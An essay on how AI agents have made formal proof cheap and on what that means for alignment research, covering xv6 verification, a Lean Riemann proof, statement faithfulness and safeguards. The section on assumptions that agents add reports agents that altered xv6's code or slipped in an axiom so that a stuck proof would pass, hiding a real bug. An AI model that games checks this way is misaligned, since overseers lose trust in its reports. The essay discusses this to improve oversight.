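Until recently, formalizing even a page of argument took a specialist days. Wiedijk's rule of thumb was a week of full-time work for each textbook page, and his formalization of Arrow's theorem roughly fitted it. He spent two days on a version that stayed close to the original wording, abandoned it, and finished a second version in three days. Only 442 of the file's 1,121 lines state and prove the theorem. Nearly half the file comes before them and establishes basic facts about rankings, for instance that some ranking puts a below b and c without changing the order of b and c. The same proof fills a page and a half in the original. Nipkow's formalization of it took 350 lines, or about six pages, plus about 100 lines for preliminary lemmas.

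*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that formalizing the four colour theorem took five years and the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took eleven. It also gives an early sign that AI can shorten this work. People took a year and a half to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, while a sharper version took three weeks with AI help. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's contribution, because by then Lean's library contained most of the background and experts had split the proof into small lemmas.

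### Prices in late 2026

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report in unusual detail what their proofs required. They used AI agents running Anthropic's Claude to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in Rocq. The core of xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and the formal development has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code. The two researchers finished in 102 days. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, not counting the rent of several cloud machines or their own time. They typed at least 6,058 prompts, typically about 13 words long, and did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them.

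The agents produced about 12,000 lines a day, while Wiedijk wrote fewer than 400 a day on the successful attempt. But line count is a poor measure of the work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long. A 76,000-line version followed five days later. Rubinstein (2026) reports successful checks of both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

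The human effort behind such results varies just as widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of Alpöge's work as months of repeated attempts under expert guidance. Most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Some of them lacked a complete formal proof, and *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has since completed three of those proofs, one of which needed 108 auxiliary claims.

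Revising a formal proof also takes little work now. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match changes in the xv6 code, and the typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12 hours, partly because a new check in the code required a change to the specification. Someone studying an argument about agents could likewise drop the completeness axiom and ask an AI system which lemmas still hold.

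Attempting a proof now takes so little effort that even failed attempts are useful for research. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of a specification, they asked an agent to prove it anyway, expecting the attempt to fail, and learned from the places where it got stuck. Another stuck proof led them to a bug that could crash xv6 when a program was working in a deleted directory.

Most arguments about utility, shutdown and power-seeking are only a few pages long, and AI systems have already proved a version of Nash's theorem. Writing the proofs should therefore no longer be the obstacle, at least where a library already supplies the definitions. Min and colleagues argue that in areas without such a library, the main work is building the definitions.

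### Is the statement faithful?

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends overseeing AI systems by having the machine check the proof while a human checks the statement. Fermat's last theorem fits in a sentence, but its proof fills hundreds of pages.

Other statements are much longer. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's own definitions and about 21,000 lines of a standard model of the processor. That is less than 2% of the whole development, but it is still a lot to read, and no program can check whether it specifies the right thing. People also spend time deciding what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the project.

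The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had vetted it. Volunteers put that statement in a file of its own, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Alignment researchers, however, have no agreed definition of "corrigible" to compare a theorem with.

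Wiedijk describes an Isabelle file that defined a prime as a number with exactly two divisors. That definition works for positive whole numbers, but the file used all the integers, and 5 is divisible by 1, 5, −1 and −5. No integer met the definition. (The file presumably also required a prime to be greater than 1, since 1 and −1 do have exactly two integer divisors.) Several lemmas of the form "if p is prime, then ..." were therefore vacuously true, and Isabelle accepted them.

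A program can check a new statement by trying to prove it equivalent to a trusted one. Practical checkers allow only simple steps in these proofs, because any two theorems can be proved from each other using known mathematics. Without that limit, 1 + 1 = 2 would count as equivalent to Fermat's last theorem. Min and colleagues report that one such checker is right 98% of the time when it declares two statements equivalent, but it recognizes only 48% of the pairs that really are equivalent. It can also wrongly declare two easy truths equivalent, such as n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n.

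Min and colleagues add that equivalence is partly subjective. They give an integral whose value is 1/4. Most readers would not accept "1/4 is greater than 0" as a translation of "this integral is greater than 0", although a short calculation turns one into the other. Readers have to judge how much calculation a translation may leave out.

AI systems still get many statements wrong. Chen and colleagues tested their system on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, using two language models. Lean accepted 97% and 99% of the resulting statements as well formed, but only 57% and 62% also passed a review of their meaning. When the same models used Claude Code, a general-purpose programming tool, those pass rates were 41% and 29%. An AI model did the reviewing, so these figures are approximate. Neither of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, and stronger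 ones may make fewer mistakes.

People make such mistakes too. Min and colleagues cite a 2025 study that corrected 118 of the 371 human-written statements (32%) in ProofNet, a collection for testing AI systems. In another collection, PutnamBench, users have found at least 58 errors among 672 statements (9%). An expert's statement is therefore not automatically a safe standard for judging the AI's version.

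### Assumptions that AI agents add

An AI agent can also introduce hidden assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents made implicit assumptions about the goal, the shape of the proof and the purpose of the code, and that reviewing them all was infeasible. They often restarted with a fresh agent and asked it to explain the state of the project, which revealed some of these assumptions.

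One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the machine restarts each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. No real machine does this, so the theorem did not apply to real crashes. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether every part of the project was finished.

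In another case, agents could not prove a claim about how xv6 creates files. In one attempt they changed xv6's code so that the proof would succeed, and in another they added an axiom. The obstacle was a bug elsewhere in the code. If nobody had noticed the axiom, the finished proof would have hidden the error that the formalization was supposed to find. An agent that formalizes an argument about shutdown could likewise add the argument's missing premise without saying so.

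An agent may also prove the theorem in its own way. Chen and colleagues report that their agent replaced some constructions in the original proofs with more convenient ones. For example, where a proof needs a number at least as large as both A and B, the original might use the larger of the two, while the agent uses A + B + 1. This is harmless if the aim is to establish the theorem, but it may leave the original argument untested. If an AI system had found its own proof of Arrow's theorem, that proof would not have shown that Geanakoplos's skips a case.

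Chen and colleagues' system therefore ends by comparing the formal proof with the original. A separate AI agent looks for missing steps, unsupported assumptions and arguments that replace the author's. The agent's report may be more useful than the formal proof to someone looking for hidden assumptions.

### Safeguards

Short definitions help a reader understand a theorem's statement. Wiedijk first named notions such as "constitution" and "dictatorship", then removed the names because each was used only once and made the statement harder to read. The final statement uses only standard notions, such as pairs, relations and the number 3. A reader can spot a reversed preference in a definition this short, as in Li's rule about deference to humans. Short definitions do not help if the reader shares the author's misunderstanding, as could happen with Wiedijk's first reading of unanimity, which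 looked natural.

Sanity lemmas are simple facts that should follow if a definition is right. Wiedijk proved eleven about rankings. An attempt to prove that 2 is prime would have failed at once under the faulty definition of a prime. These lemmas catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, but they take almost no effort now that AI can write the proofs.

Looking for an example that satisfies the premises would have exposed both the faulty definition of a prime and Gödel's inconsistent premises. As with Li's axioms, a trivial example is not enough.

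Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar concern, because their main theorem only restricts what xv6 may print, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. They therefore ran xv6, typed a command and saw the right output. A theorem that an AI system never takes a harmful action needs the same kind of test, since a system that never acts would also satisfy it.

Two teams can catch mistakes that only one of them makes by defining the same notion separately and then trying to prove that their definitions agree. Such a proof is informative because two definitions can both be correct mathematics and still not be equivalent, whereas any two proved theorems are trivially equivalent. If Nipkow and Wiedijk had compared their versions of independence, the proof would have failed for voters whose rankings contain ties. The comparison can still miss mistakes that both teams make. For example, Nipkow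 and Wiedijk both described the dictator as more powerful than the theorem allows.

AI agents can also review each other's work. One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents spent about two days revising a design without success. A second agent found deep problems in it, and a third found more. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the original agent finished the proof in two hours. But agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who work separately.

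An axiom report revealed the axiom an agent added to the xv6 proof, and Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. But such a report doesn't list assumptions inside the theorem itself, like the one about a fresh disk. Proof checkers can also have bugs, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independently written ones on the Riemann proof.

Only tests against the real system can show whether a formal model matches it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real processor board and a simulated chip, and compared the results with their formal model of the computer. They found 35 discrepancies. In one, the model assumed that the disk handles requests in the order it receives them, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They had to correct the model and redo some proofs. Testing a model of an AI agent is harder, because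 no trained system has a specification as precise as a processor's.

### False confidence, easy targets and unreadable proofs

Miranda writes that a wrong statement with a valid proof "is worse than no proof at all". A reader who sees that Lean has accepted a theorem about an "aligned" AI may trust it more than an essay with the same gaps. Li's definition shows how misplaced that trust can be. Miranda also reports a colleague's worry about students who worked with AI tools and were sure they had found something, but could not explain why or spot the errors in it. A formal proof reduces how much they need to understand, but they still have to understand the statement.

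When proofs take little work, researchers may also concentrate on questions that are easy to formalize. The machine-checked results about debate and about programs that read each other's code started from precise mathematical definitions, which are missing for questions about what goals a trained system has or whether people can understand its reasons. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents were good at writing proofs but poor at inventing suitable concepts. When they verified the part of xv6 that stores files, the agents reasoned about individual disk blocks until the researchers made them use the concepts of files and directories. If AI systems have the same weakness in alignment research, they will make the most progress where people have already found the right concepts.

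A proof may also be correct without anyone understanding it. Torres reports that Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide within two days, with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the main step to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Torres cites a prediction that mathematicians will probably accept the proof before anyone understands it.

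Understanding the proof of a theorem about AI agents matters in practice, because people want to know which premises the result depends on and what happens if one of them is only roughly true. A long machine-written proof may not make this clear. They can learn some of this by removing or weakening premises one at a time and asking for a new proof or a countermodel. The drop from 17 million lines to 76,000 suggests that the first proof an AI system finds may be far longer than necessary.

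### Should alignment researchers formalize their questions now?

Some alignment researchers want to state their questions formally as soon as possible. They mainly argue that a powerful theorem prover is useless to someone who has not written down what it should prove. Miranda adds that as AI-written arguments become increasingly superhuman, experts will not be able to review them by informal reading. With a formal statement, people can accept a result without following every step of a proof that no human could have found.

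Formalization could also make it easier to compare approaches to alignment. One proposal is a table with a row for each approach and a column for each assumption. Researchers would rank the approaches by how well supported their assumptions are, and make progress by replacing broad assumptions with narrower, testable ones. For example, a proof might assume that a training method never produces deceptive systems, and a later version might derive this from facts about the training data. Supporters also hope that a proved guarantee would still hold as systems become more capable or meet unfamiliar situations, where past tests are a poor guide.

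Sceptics reply that formal methods take assumptions as given, while much of alignment research is working out what to assume. Formalizing too early could commit researchers to the wrong concepts. The xv6 project offers some support for this. Several times an agent kept producing lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich concluded that they had not fully understood the problem. They discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. In three cases they needed three attempts. But the failed attempts also helped them understand the problem, which suggests that formalizing early is less risky if researchers are willing to throw the result away.

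A more serious doubt is whether the premises of such a theorem can be true of a real system. For example, a proof might treat training as a smooth process, when it actually moves in small jumps. At a point where the process could go either way, a jump might take the system somewhere the theorem rules out, making it unsafe even though the proof is valid. Programming errors and departures from the planned training could have the same effect. Sceptics therefore put more trust in repeated experiments, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the model.

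Defenders answer that experiments can test premises as well as systems, and that a theorem with imperfect premises can still be evidence. A proof helps if people have better grounds for its premises than they had for its conclusion. A proof of the coherence argument would therefore help little if it assumed that advanced agents have complete preferences. The off-switch theorem helps more in settings where researchers can measure how often people approve a harmful plan or reject a good one.

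People also disagree about how much of the subject can be formalized. Miranda sees no principled reason why feelings, values or relationships should be exempt. Even if that is right, people may not agree on how to define them. A more ordinary difficulty arises with theorems about debate between AI systems, which concern a fixed computation with a definite answer. Whether a bridge design is safe is not that kind of question, because an engineer has to decide how detailed a simulation to trust, and two debaters could disagree about that. One possible repair is to let each debater name a level of detail beyond which the answer will not change, then have them debate the result at the finer of the two levels. The repaired theorem would have to assume that the simulations approach the truth as they become more detailed.

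Lower prices weaken the practical objection that developers who stop to prove things will fall behind those who don't, since a proof that takes an afternoon causes little delay. But verifying xv6 still took two experts more than three months, even though they had its complete source code and a precise description of the hardware. Developers of a large language model have the program that runs it and billions of learned numbers, but no comparable description of what those numbers make it do.
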